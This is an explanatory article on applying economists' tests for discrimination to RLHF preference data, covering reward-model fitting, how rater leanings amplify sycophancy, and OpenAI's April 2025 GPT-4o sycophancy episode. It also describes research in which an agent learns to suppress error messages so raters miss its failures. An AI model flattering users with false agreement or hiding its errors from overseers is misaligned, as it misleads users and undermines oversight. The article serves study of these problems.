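# Detecting systematic bias in human feedback data with tests from the economics of discrimination

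## How rater choices train a model, and why consistent errors survive

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to adjust a language model. Raters compare two responses to the same request and say which is better, and developers use many thousands of these choices to make the preferred kind of response more likely. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, and it remains one stage in training chat models.

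Some of the raters' choices are mistakes. A rater may misread a response, be tired, or not know the subject, and these errors can favor either response. Other mistakes consistently lean one way. If raters pick the response that agrees with the user more often than its quality warrants, the tuned model will agree too much. The choices alone rarely show whether this has happened, because agreeing is often right. Economists who study discrimination face a similar problem. A bank that refuses more applicants from one group may be prejudiced, or it may be reacting to real differences in how often loans go bad, and economists have built a series of tests to tell the two apart. Whether these tests can work on feedback data depends first on how that data enters training.

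### Collecting the choices

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers start with a model that only continues text and train it to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which scores responses. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

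The preferences come from raters, people whom a developer pays or invites to read a prompt and two responses and pick the better response (much of the literature calls them annotators). The record of each pick is a preference label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that a label holds little more than the prompt, the two responses and the pick, often with a time but only sometimes with a code for the rater.

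*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a typical case. A user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think so but are not sure. One response tells the user they are basically right. The other says no, and explains that a person who eats too little may lose muscle, which is a different process. A rater picks one of the two. The second response is better here because the user's belief is false, but a response that disputes the user would be wrong on a prompt where the user is right.

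Endorsing the user's belief is a trait of a response, just as length is. A model's tendency to affirm what a user believes, even against the facts, is usually called sycophancy. The tests described later treat a response's traits the way studies of discrimination treat race or sex.

### Fitting scores to choices

A reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-following model with one extra output, a single number for each response. To connect these numbers with the raters' picks, developers mostly rely on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

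P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 0.5 gives 62%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the response the rater picked. Suppose the endorsing response leads by 0.5. The loss is 0.47 if the rater picked it and 0.97 if the rater picked the disputing response, in which case training narrows the lead a little. Over a whole dataset, these adjustments balance where the average loss is lowest. If raters pick the endorsing response in 62 of every 100 comparable pairs, this happens when its lead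 equals the logarithm of the raters' odds, 62/38, or about 0.5.

The loss doesn't depend on why a rater picked a response or whether the pick was right. The reward model can also learn to favor a trait that no one has labeled. If raters tend to pick responses that contain certain phrases, such as "you're basically right", those phrases will raise the score.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. Lambert describes it as a simpler way to solve the same problem. Any bias in the labels then affects the language model directly. For mathematics and code, developers now do much of their tuning without rater choices, using rewards that a program can check, such as a correct final answer. Preference labels matter most for qualities that a program cannot check, such as tone,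 helpfulness and the handling of doubtful claims. AI systems now supply many of these labels, and academic studies find them about as good as human ones, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

If careless raters pick at random between two equally good responses, each response should win half the time. The observed share will typically miss 50% by about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and by about half a point with 10,000, so enough data makes this kind of error negligible.

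When one response is better, careless errors shrink its lead in score, and more data will not restore it. Suppose attentive raters would pick the better response 73% of the time, but a fifth of the labels are reversed at random. The better response then wins about 64% of the time, and its lead falls from 1 to 0.57. It still scores higher, and the errors have not favored any trait.

Experiments show that reward models can tolerate many wrong labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in several preference datasets and found that the reward models' accuracy was fairly robust in all of them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomised different shares of the training labels and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The average score was 0.80 with a quarter of the labels randomised, 0.76 with half and 0.72 with three quarters.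 It fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, only when every label was random.

Accuracy of this kind only records which response scores higher. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) also measured the gap between the scores. In the smaller of two reward models, accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels swapped, but the average gap had halved once 16% were swapped. In the larger model, it halved at 33%. The gap shrank long before the order changed, as the arithmetic predicts. Noisier labels also had a more harmful effect. The correlation between score and response length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, so a reward model can develop a bias even when its labels carry no usable signal.

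A consistent error behaves differently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out the algebra in a few lines. Let p be the chance that raters pick a certain kind of response when nothing distorts their judgement, let f be the share of labels affected by some distortion, and let d be the amount by which the distortion shifts the chance. The share that enters training is

p + f × d

Collecting more labels does not remove a consistent error. Suppose raters choose evenly between two responses, but a bias shifts a fifth of the labels 15 percentage points toward one of them. That response then wins 53% of comparisons instead of 50%, and the reward model learns to score it 0.12 higher. Ten times as many labels would only make the estimate of 53% more precise.

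Raters who work under the same conditions can also make the same errors. In another example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk take 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements within a group. Their labels are then only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. This makes the estimate less certain but does not change the 3-point shift. Checking raters against one another is also a poor safeguard, since people who share a lean will agree. The paper proposes a hypothesis about how stress affects raters and a plan for testing it, and its numbers are invented for illustration. The algebra holds for any shared lean, including one towards agreeable answers.

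Some of the error in real feedback seems to be of this consistent kind. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from two public datasets. The mean rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If those raters had only been noisy, the averages should have stayed roughly the same, though part of the change may reflect the loss of their opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that pooling labels works well when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response meet those conditions.

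Wrong labels change a reward model more when they fall on close comparisons. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score, the smaller reward model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs. Swapping the same number among the clearest pairs reversed 23%. A rater's mild liking for agreement is also most likely to decide the choice when a pair is close, and a developer's written instructions are unlikely to prevent this. Lambert remarks that people often don't think to include the human failings behind such subtle biases in the criteria they give raters.

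### What tuning does to a small lead

How much a lead of 0.5 in score changes a model's behaviour depends on how hard the developer tunes it. Shapira and colleagues worked out the exact relation for an idealised case.

They start from the usual objective, which is to raise the average score while paying a penalty for moving away from the original model. A number β sets the balance, and a larger β means stronger tuning. The best solution has a simple form. Take the original probability of each response, multiply it by exp(βr), where r is its score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Now let g equal 1 for a response that has the trait and 0 for one that lacks it. The change in how often the trait appears is

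change = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / average of exp(βr)

with both the covariance and the average taken over the original model's responses. The covariance is positive when responses with the trait tend to have high values of exp(βr). The direction of the change is therefore knowable before any tuning takes place, by sampling responses from the original model and scoring them.

When β is small, the expression reduces to

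change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average score with the trait − average score without it)

where p is the original share of responses with the trait. Under weak tuning, then, endorsement of false beliefs goes up if endorsing responses have the higher average score on those prompts, and goes down if they have the lower.

For a worked case, take prompts on which an endorsing and a disputing response are equally good, say because the user's belief is half right. The original model endorses 30% of the time. Raters nevertheless pick the endorsing response in 62% of pairs, so it leads by 0.5. To keep the sum simple, let every endorsing response score 0.5 and every disputing response 0, and set β to 2. The weight on an endorsing response is exp(2 × 0.5), or 2.72, and the weight on a disputing response is 1. The new share is

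(0.30 × 2.72) / (0.30 × 2.72 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.54

If the raters had no lean, the share would have stayed at 30%. The table gives the results for other tuning strengths and for raters who lean only to 53%.

| Tuning strength β | Endorsing share if raters pick endorsement 53% of the time | Endorsing share if raters pick endorsement 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 41% |
| 2 | 35% | 54% |
| 4 | 41% | 76% |
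| 8 | 53% | 96% |

Strong tuning on a slight lean shifts the model about as much as moderate tuning on a large one. The shift also depends on how often the original model endorses. At β = 2 and with the larger lean, a model that starts out endorsing 2% of the time would rise to only about 5%, because the factor p(1 − p) is small when the original model nearly always answers one way.

Shapira and colleagues trace the endorsing responses' lead back to the raters with a statistic for bias. They use only mixed pairs, which contain one endorsing and one disputing response. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters pick the endorsing response, then average over the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, this average equals the gap in average score between endorsing and disputing responses. In the worked case, it is about 0.5.

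Endorsement can win most comparisons and still become rarer under weak tuning, because the effect of weak tuning depends on the average log-odds of winning, not the win rate. Suppose nine in ten endorsing responses beat their rivals 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Endorsement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak tuning would make endorsement slightly rarer. Under strong tuning, the few highest scores matter much more, because responses are weighted by exp(βr). Suppose instead that all endorsing responses score 1, and that disputing responses score 0 except for one in ten that scores 5. If endorsement starts at a 30% share, it rises to 31% at β = 0.1 but falls to 7% at β = 1.

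Real raters do not follow the formula exactly. For this case, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result, which requires the statistic to exceed a margin that grows with the formula's average error. If all the probabilities involved are between 10% and 90%, an average error of 2 percentage points requires a statistic above 0.22. The statistic in the worked example is 0.5, so it meets this requirement.

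The statistic also measures the net effect of everything raters care about, which limits its use as a test of bias. In the muscle question, where the user is wrong, suppose raters value correctness at 1 point and agreement at 0.5. The correction still leads by 0.5, and tuning at β = 2 cuts endorsement of the false belief from 30% to 14%. If raters placed no value on agreement, it would fall to 5%. The statistic is negative and the model has improved, but the raters' taste for agreement leaves it endorsing the false belief more than twice as often as it otherwise would.

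### What the experiments found

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions from existing test sets and added a user's mistaken view, either as a hesitant suggestion or as a challenge to a correct answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The supportive responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The share of prompts where support scored higher was similar across three reward models of very different sizes, and slightly larger for the challenges.

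The researchers next tested whether these gaps predict behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where agreement had the higher average score and rarer on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

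The agreement between theory and behaviour is good evidence for the mechanism. The 30 to 40% figure is weaker evidence. The instruction to support the user also forbade any hint that the user might be wrong, so the endorsing responses may have sounded more confident or more encouraging, and a reward model may have been responding to that tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem and did not control for length or warmth. A gap in a reward model's scores can also come from a poor fit to the labels, so the figure does not measure the share of prompts on which raters themselves are biased. Shapira and colleagues cite separate evidence that raters favour agreement.

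### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

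OpenAI said the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. Its shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures on how much each change contributed, so the episode illustrates how user feedback can make a model more sycophantic but doesn't measure the size of that effect.

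In thumbs-up data, unlike the work of paid raters, the person who rates the response also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that bias towards agreement is strongest in this arrangement, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the response that agrees with it.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users went well. The company judged the model in that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train it. If users tended to rate agreement more highly, their ratings would have pushed the model towards agreement in training and then made the update look better in the trial.

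## What counts as bias in a rating

Suppose one response in each pair endorses the user's belief and the other disputes it, and raters pick the endorsing response 62% of the time. Several kinds of rater could produce that figure. Some may prefer responses that agree with the user. Others may know little about the subject but know that people who ask this sort of question are usually right, so they treat agreement as a sign of a correct answer. Others may make the same assumption about users who are usually wrong. Raters whose belief about users is accurate have done nothing a developer should want to fix, even though their win rate is the same as the others'. Economists drew the same distinctions for employers and lenders, and their definitions apply to ratings with some adjustment.

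### From loans to labels

| Study of discrimination | Preference data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision maker, such as a loan officer or judge | Rater | A person comparing two answers about muscle and fat |
| Applicant or defendant | Response | One of the two answers |
| Group, such as race or sex | Trait | The answer endorses the user's belief |
| Repayment of the loan | Criterion, a fact found independently of the rater about which response was better | A physiology text shows whether the belief is true |
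| Legal mandate | Rating instructions | "Pick the more accurate answer" |
| Threshold for approving a loan | Threshold, how likely a response must seem to be the better one before the rater picks it | The endorsing answer wins if it seems at least 50% likely to be better |

The analogy with lending is inexact. A loan officer can approve two applicants or refuse both, while a rater usually has to pick exactly one of two responses, so the rater's two thresholds are linked. If a rater picks the endorsing response whenever it seems at least 40% likely to be better, the disputing response has to seem more than 60% likely to be better. The thresholds add up to 100%, so they can only be equal at 50%. A bank that treats everyone alike could set its common threshold anywhere, so in this respect bias is easier to judge in ratings than in loans. The link is weaker when the rating form allows ties.

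Rating a response also differs from judging a person. The law may forbid a lender to use race even where race predicts default, because applicants have a claim to be judged on their own merits. A response has no such claim, so a rater may use its agreement with the user as a clue to its quality if the clue is accurate. Agreement can even be part of that quality, since a response that endorses a true belief is correct partly because it does so. A rater who favors agreement too much need not treat anyone unfairly, but the labels are still wrong, and they harm later users, who are told that their false beliefs are true.

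### Tastes, accurate clues and mistaken beliefs

Gary Becker began the economic study of discrimination in the 1950s by dropping the assumption that employers care only about how productive a worker is. Becker (1992) recalls in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* that he used "discrimination coefficients" to account for attitudes to race, sex and other personal characteristics. An employer with such a coefficient acts as if hiring from the disliked group carried an extra cost, and so demands more of its members. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. Similarly, a rater with a taste for agreement gives extra credit to a response that agrees, regardless of its quality.

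In the early 1970s Edmund Phelps and Arrow (1971), in *The Theory of Discrimination*, developed an explanation that needs no dislike. An employer cannot see productivity directly, so group membership may serve as a clue to it. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out a simple version. The employer sees a test score y, which equals true skill plus a random error. If skill and error both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of a worker's skill is

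estimate = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × y

where γ is the variance of skill divided by the sum of the variances of skill and error. A reliable test has a γ near 1, and the employer can nearly ignore the group. With a poor test γ is small, and the group average does most of the work. Two workers with the same score then receive different estimates if their groups differ in average skill or if the test is more reliable for one group. This is statistical discrimination, and in the classic models the employer's beliefs about the groups are correct.

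Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, study employers who use statistical reasoning about groups to judge workers but start from incorrect beliefs. They may misjudge the group averages, how much skill varies within a group, or how reliable the test is. Economists have seldom looked for such errors. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. They found that 49 tested whether tastes or statistical reasoning explained the results, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

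Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, turns these ideas into definitions that refer only to decisions and outcomes. He describes a judge who decides whom to release before trial. Let Y be 1 if a defendant would commit misconduct after release, R the defendant's race, and S whatever else the judge notices. The judge practices accurate statistical discrimination if there is some S for which her ranking of defendants matches a correct estimate of their risk and she follows the rule

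release if P(Y = 1 | R, S) ≤ t

with one threshold t for everyone. She practices taste-based discrimination if the estimates are correct but t differs by race. If no S makes either description fit, Hull says that she has biased beliefs. He counts both tastes and biased beliefs as racial bias.

For ratings the inequality turns round, because a rater looks for the better response while a judge tries to avoid a bad outcome. Let Q be 1 if the criterion shows that a response was the better of its pair, and let g be its trait. The rater picks the response if

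P(Q = 1 | g, S) ≥ t(g)

An unbiased rater estimates this probability correctly from what they noticed and uses a 50% threshold for both traits. They may take g into account when estimating the probability, but not when setting the threshold.

Hull's category of biased beliefs also includes a judge who makes accurate predictions about the wrong outcome, such as one outside her mandate. Economists call this omitted payoff bias. A rater would fall into this category if she correctly judged which answer the user will enjoy when the instructions ask which is more accurate.

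### A taste and a mistaken belief can give the same labels

Hull shows with a short piece of algebra that a judge's decisions may not reveal whether she has a taste or a mistaken belief. The same algebra works for a rater. Take pairs in which endorsing responses are on average half a point worse than their disputing rivals, because users are often wrong on this subject. The rater forms an impression of how far the endorsing response is ahead, and the impression deserves a weight of 0.6. The correct estimate of the lead is therefore

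0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × impression

An accurate rater with no taste for agreement picks the endorsing response when the estimate is above zero, which requires an impression above 0.33. An accurate rater with a taste for agreement worth 0.2 points picks it when the estimate is above −0.2, so any impression above zero is enough. Another rater has no taste for agreement but believes that the two kinds of response are equally good on average. The first term of this rater's estimate is zero, so any impression above zero is again enough, and this rater would give the same label on every pair as the rater with the taste for agreement.

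A bonus of b has the same effect as overestimating the trait's average quality by b / (1 − γ), which here is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. Bohren and colleagues show that a range of combinations of tastes and beliefs can produce any given pattern of decisions. The table lists some of the combinations for this example.

| Rater | Assumed average lead of endorsement | Weight on own impression | Bonus for agreement | Picks endorsement if impression is above |
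|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, no taste | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Accurate, likes agreement | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Thinks users are right more often than they are | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Some of each | −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Trusts own impression completely | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last rater knows how often users are wrong but ignores it because they trust their own reading. This rater's labels would be indistinguishable from those of a rater who likes agreement.

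The example also shows that a win rate is weak evidence of bias. If impressions have a standard deviation of 1, the four biased raters pick the endorsing response in only 31% of pairs, even though they favor it too much. The accurate rater picks it in 20%, although it is the better response in 26%. Aigner and Cain's employers avoid such a gap because they pay each worker the estimated amount, so average pay equals average skill. A rater has to pick a winner, and when impressions are unreliable, an accurate rater will pick the weaker kind of response less often than it is the better one.

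A rater's errors can also cancel out. A rater who overestimates users but dislikes flattery may produce the same labels as an accurate rater, and would then count as accurate under Hull's definitions. Hull stresses that these categories describe how a person's decisions look and may not match what the person intended. Evidence about borderline cases can sometimes narrow the possible explanations.

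### When the cause matters

The reward model learns the same thing from a label whatever its cause, but the cause matters to a developer who wants to correct the labels or use the same raters on other prompts.

Suppose the raters in the table move to a subject where endorsing and disputing responses are equally good on average. The rater who always assumed this is now accurate and picks the endorsing response in 50% of pairs. The rater with a taste for agreement picks it in 63%. Their labels on the old prompts were identical, so a correction estimated from those labels would work for only one of them on the new subject.

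The remedies differ as well. A developer can tell raters how often users are right, or train them to check. This should help with a mistaken belief but has no obvious effect on a taste, which may call for different raters or for giving some labels less weight. Bohren and colleagues tested the effect of information in a hiring experiment on an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had 589 "workers" answer 50 mathematics questions, then asked 577 "employers" to make wage offers to 20 workers each on the basis of short profiles. Employers offered Indian workers 2.14 cents more than Americans on average, although the Americans had scored 0.65 points higher, a difference that could be chance. When asked, employers said they expected Indians to score 2.72 points higher, which was more than enough to explain the offers. Without that answer, anyone who assumed the employers' beliefs were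 accurate would have inferred a taste for Indian workers.

The researchers then told the employers the true average scores and had each make ten more offers. The premium for Indian workers fell by half. The gap in men's favor grew from about 1.1 to 1.7 cents, because men had scored 3.3 points higher than women and employers had expected a difference of only 1.9. Correcting a belief can therefore widen a difference in treatment. Giving raters accurate information about users could likewise raise or lower the win rate of agreement, depending on the direction of the raters' error.

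The experiment gives limited evidence about causes. Bohren and colleagues did not ask about beliefs again after giving the information, and some employers may have changed their offers because they sensed the researchers expected them to. A belief may also rest on a taste, if people believe what suits their dislikes, and information may not change such a belief. Not every taste involves hostility. An employer may want to pay two groups equally out of fairness, and a rater may favor agreement out of politeness.

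Developers can also ask raters for their beliefs. If a rater says the user is probably wrong and still picks the response that endorses the error, a mistaken belief about the user cannot explain the pick. Another method, which Bohren and colleagues analyze in theory, is to supply more evidence. Suppose the raters in the table receive six independent impressions of each pair instead of one, which raises the correct weight on the evidence from 0.6 to 0.9. The rater with the mistaken average now needs an average impression above 0, close to the accurate rater's 0.06. The rater with the taste accepts anything above −0.17. More evidence gradually outweighs a mistaken average but does not remove the bonus for agreement. The added evidence must be of the same kind, because raters would have new beliefs about how far to trust a different kind, such as a link to a source.

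Aigner and Cain doubted that mistaken beliefs would last long enough to matter, because employers who overpay one group lose money to competitors who judge better, unless every employer makes the same mistake. This argument applies only weakly to raters, who seldom learn whether the response they picked was right and whose pay seldom depends on it. Aigner and Cain also noted that a persistent mistake is analytically equivalent to a taste for discrimination, a point that Hull, and Bohren and colleagues, later developed.

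### Bias relative to a stated standard

All these definitions require an outcome that the decision maker is supposed to predict. In Hull's example, that outcome is misconduct, because the law typically gives pretrial judges the narrow task of controlling it. Raters often have a broader task, such as choosing the more helpful response, and helpfulness can include accuracy, clarity and tact. If an analyst uses accuracy alone as the criterion, a rater who follows the instructions and gives some weight to tact will look biased.

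The opposite mistake is to define the standard so loosely that nothing counts as bias. Aigner and Cain warned that one can always explain discrimination away by attaching a cost to some characteristic of the group that has no direct bearing on the group's work. Likewise, one could defend any preference for agreement by saying that users enjoy it. If the instruction is only to pick the response you prefer, that defense succeeds, because the label should then record a liking for agreement. Thumbs-up ratings from users, like those in the GPT-4o episode, usually come with no stricter instruction. A developer therefore has to say what such ratings were meant to measure before calling them biased.

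A standard may also need to specify how serious each error is. If a developer considers it three times as bad to endorse a false medical belief as to dispute a true one, the rater should pick the endorsing response only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. The instructions would then require different thresholds for the two traits, and a rater who used 50% for both would favor agreement too much.

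*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explicitly assumes that a model's outputs have a quality that people could in theory know, for example because the consequences will turn out clearly good or bad, even if raters cannot see it at once. It can therefore treat raters' odd prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots as sources of error and ask how to reduce them. The assumption suits the muscle question, which has an answer in physiology, better than it suits a choice between two poems.

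One of the institute's proposals is to give less weight to raters whose confidence poorly predicts how often they are right. This could reduce the influence of mistaken beliefs, but it may miss a taste for agreeable responses if the form asks only how likely each response is to be correct. A rater can answer that question accurately and still pick the more agreeable one.

### What raters could not see

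A rater can also be wrong because the necessary facts were hidden. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes raters who see only part of what an AI system did and fill in the rest from their beliefs. In its main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, either the agent never tried to install it or the installation failed and the agent hid the error.

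Suppose a skipped installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −2, and a failure with a hidden error −4, and that 80% of silent logs conceal a failure. A rater who knows this values a silent log at −3.2 and prefers the visible error. The rater will be wrong about the 20% of silent logs that conceal nothing, but only because information is missing, and no rule based on the same log would do better. A rater who thinks that only 20% of silent logs conceal a failure values a silent log at −0.8 and prefers it to the visible error. This rater has the same information but is biased by a mistaken belief.

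Lang and colleagues prove that training on such mistaken judgements can favor an agent that hides its errors, and they confirm this in small simulations with artificial raters. They also note that raters who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback on average, even if they saw nothing. They call this case unrealistic, and training makes it harder to achieve, because raters' initially accurate beliefs about silent logs will become mistaken if the agent learns to hide errors more often.

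Hull takes a similar view of inattention. A judge may overlook part of what a defendant says and still draw accurate conclusions from the rest. Hull asks whether some set of information would make the decisions accurate, so he considers this judge unbiased. The economists Ivan Canay, Magne Mogstad and Jack Mountjoy instead define bias relative to a specified set of information, which could include what the judge missed. By Hull's definition, a rater who skims both responses is unbiased if they make correct use of what they noticed, though a developer may still want them to read more carefully.

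Even when raters use a clue accurately, problems can arise once a model trains on their labels. Becker describes how, in the theories of Phelps and Arrow, a belief that a minority is less productive can become true because its members then see less reason to invest in education and skills. In ratings, relying on a clue can instead make it less reliable. Suppose users are right 70% of the time, and a model endorses 90% of their true beliefs and 20% of their false ones. About 91% of its endorsements are then correct, so a rater who cannot check the facts is right to treat agreement with the user as a sign that the answer is correct. If tuning on those labels leads the model to endorse 95% of true beliefs and 60% of false ones, only 79% of its endorsements are correct.

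## Comparing how often each trait wins

The simplest test for discrimination, which economists call a benchmark test, compares how often a decision maker chooses people from different groups. Between 2008 and 2011, New York police officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic ones, as Jung and colleagues (2018) report in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for both minorities as for white pedestrians. A raw gap can have causes other than discrimination, so analysts usually adjust it for other recorded differences, such as the suspected crime, and treat what remains as a sign of discrimination.

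The same comparison works on preference labels. It needs no information about which response was really better, so an analyst can run it on almost any dataset. For the same reason, it often cannot separate a bias from a sound judgement.

### A regression for pairs

The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in score into a chance of winning, also supplies the regression. The analyst replaces each response's score with a weighted sum of a few measured traits:

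P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …)))

Here d₁ is the difference between A and B in the first trait, and b₁ is the weight that best fits the raters' choices, so one extra unit of the trait gives a response a lead of b₁ in score. The model uses only differences, so anything the two responses share, including the difficulty of the prompt, cancels out, which is an advantage over a study of loan applicants.

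If every pair contains one endorsing and one disputing response, the analyst can always list the endorsing one first and add an intercept. The intercept then measures the raters' lean toward endorsement when the other measured traits are equal. Suppose that in half the pairs the two responses are equally long and the endorsing one wins 62% of the time. In the other half, the endorsing response is 100 words shorter and wins 50% of the time. Its raw win rate is 56%. The regression gives a weight of 0.49 on each extra 100 words and an intercept of 0.49, which corresponds to a 62% win rate at equal length, so adjusting for length increases the estimated lean toward endorsement.

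Endorsing responses may well be shorter in practice. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, collected 14,375 responses from eight models to posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. If raters like long responses, a raw win rate will then understate how much they like agreement.

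The adjustment matters more when the pairs are less evenly matched. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) applied this regression to five reward models. On a set of short moral scenarios, every model tended to score the longer option higher, with a weight of 0.07 to 0.14 per token (a word or part of one). Ten extra tokens would therefore raise an option's chance of winning from 50% to between 67% and 80%. Yet the models' accuracy at equal length stayed within 0.03 of their raw accuracy, probably because the two kinds of scenario had almost the same average length.

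### Finding traits without naming them first

An analyst who tests only for length and agreement will miss preferences for traits that nobody thought to test. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding candidate traits in the data.

They first convert each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, here about four of 32 for each pair. A feature is positive if the first response has more of some quality and negative if the second does.

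The features have no names at this stage, so a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the second model's judgements correlate with the feature's values, and on average about 20 of the 32 features pass. They then run a logistic regression of the raters' choice on each feature, controlling for the difference in word count, and convert the result into a change in win rate at equal length.

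Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets. One contains votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare two models' responses. PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations about values, and HH-RLHF is an early Anthropic collection on helpfulness and harmlessness. The others are Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data used to train the open model Tulu 3. The table shows some of the results.

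| Dataset | Trait of the response | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Recommends concrete steps over general advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
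| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

The features seem to capture real influences on the choices. On average, using them to predict choices gave about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that a full reward model gave, though only 30% on HH-RLHF. Some Community Alignment raters had written their reasons, which matched one of the pair's active features in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

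The votes against refusals on LMArena made a reward model trained on them less accurate on safety questions. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values, they found responses that had correctly refused toxic requests, paired with responses that had complied. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 strongest examples and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores did not change detectably. The regression located these labels, but the researchers used their own standard of safety to judge them wrong.

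*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead infers written principles from raters' choices. Developers sometimes train a model to follow such a list of principles, known as a constitution, and this method works in the opposite direction. A language model reads each pair of responses along with the rater's choice, then proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to many pairs, voting for one response or marking the rule as irrelevant. The rules whose votes best match the raters' choices make up the constitution.

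To search for biases, the researchers tested 400 candidate rules on 1,000 pairs, selected the suspicious ones by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 choices. A rule to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the relevant choices in data from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) and 58% in PRISM. A rule favoring numbered lists matched between 62% and 73%, depending on the dataset. These are win rates without controls, so part of the apparent preference for lists could be a preference for longer responses.

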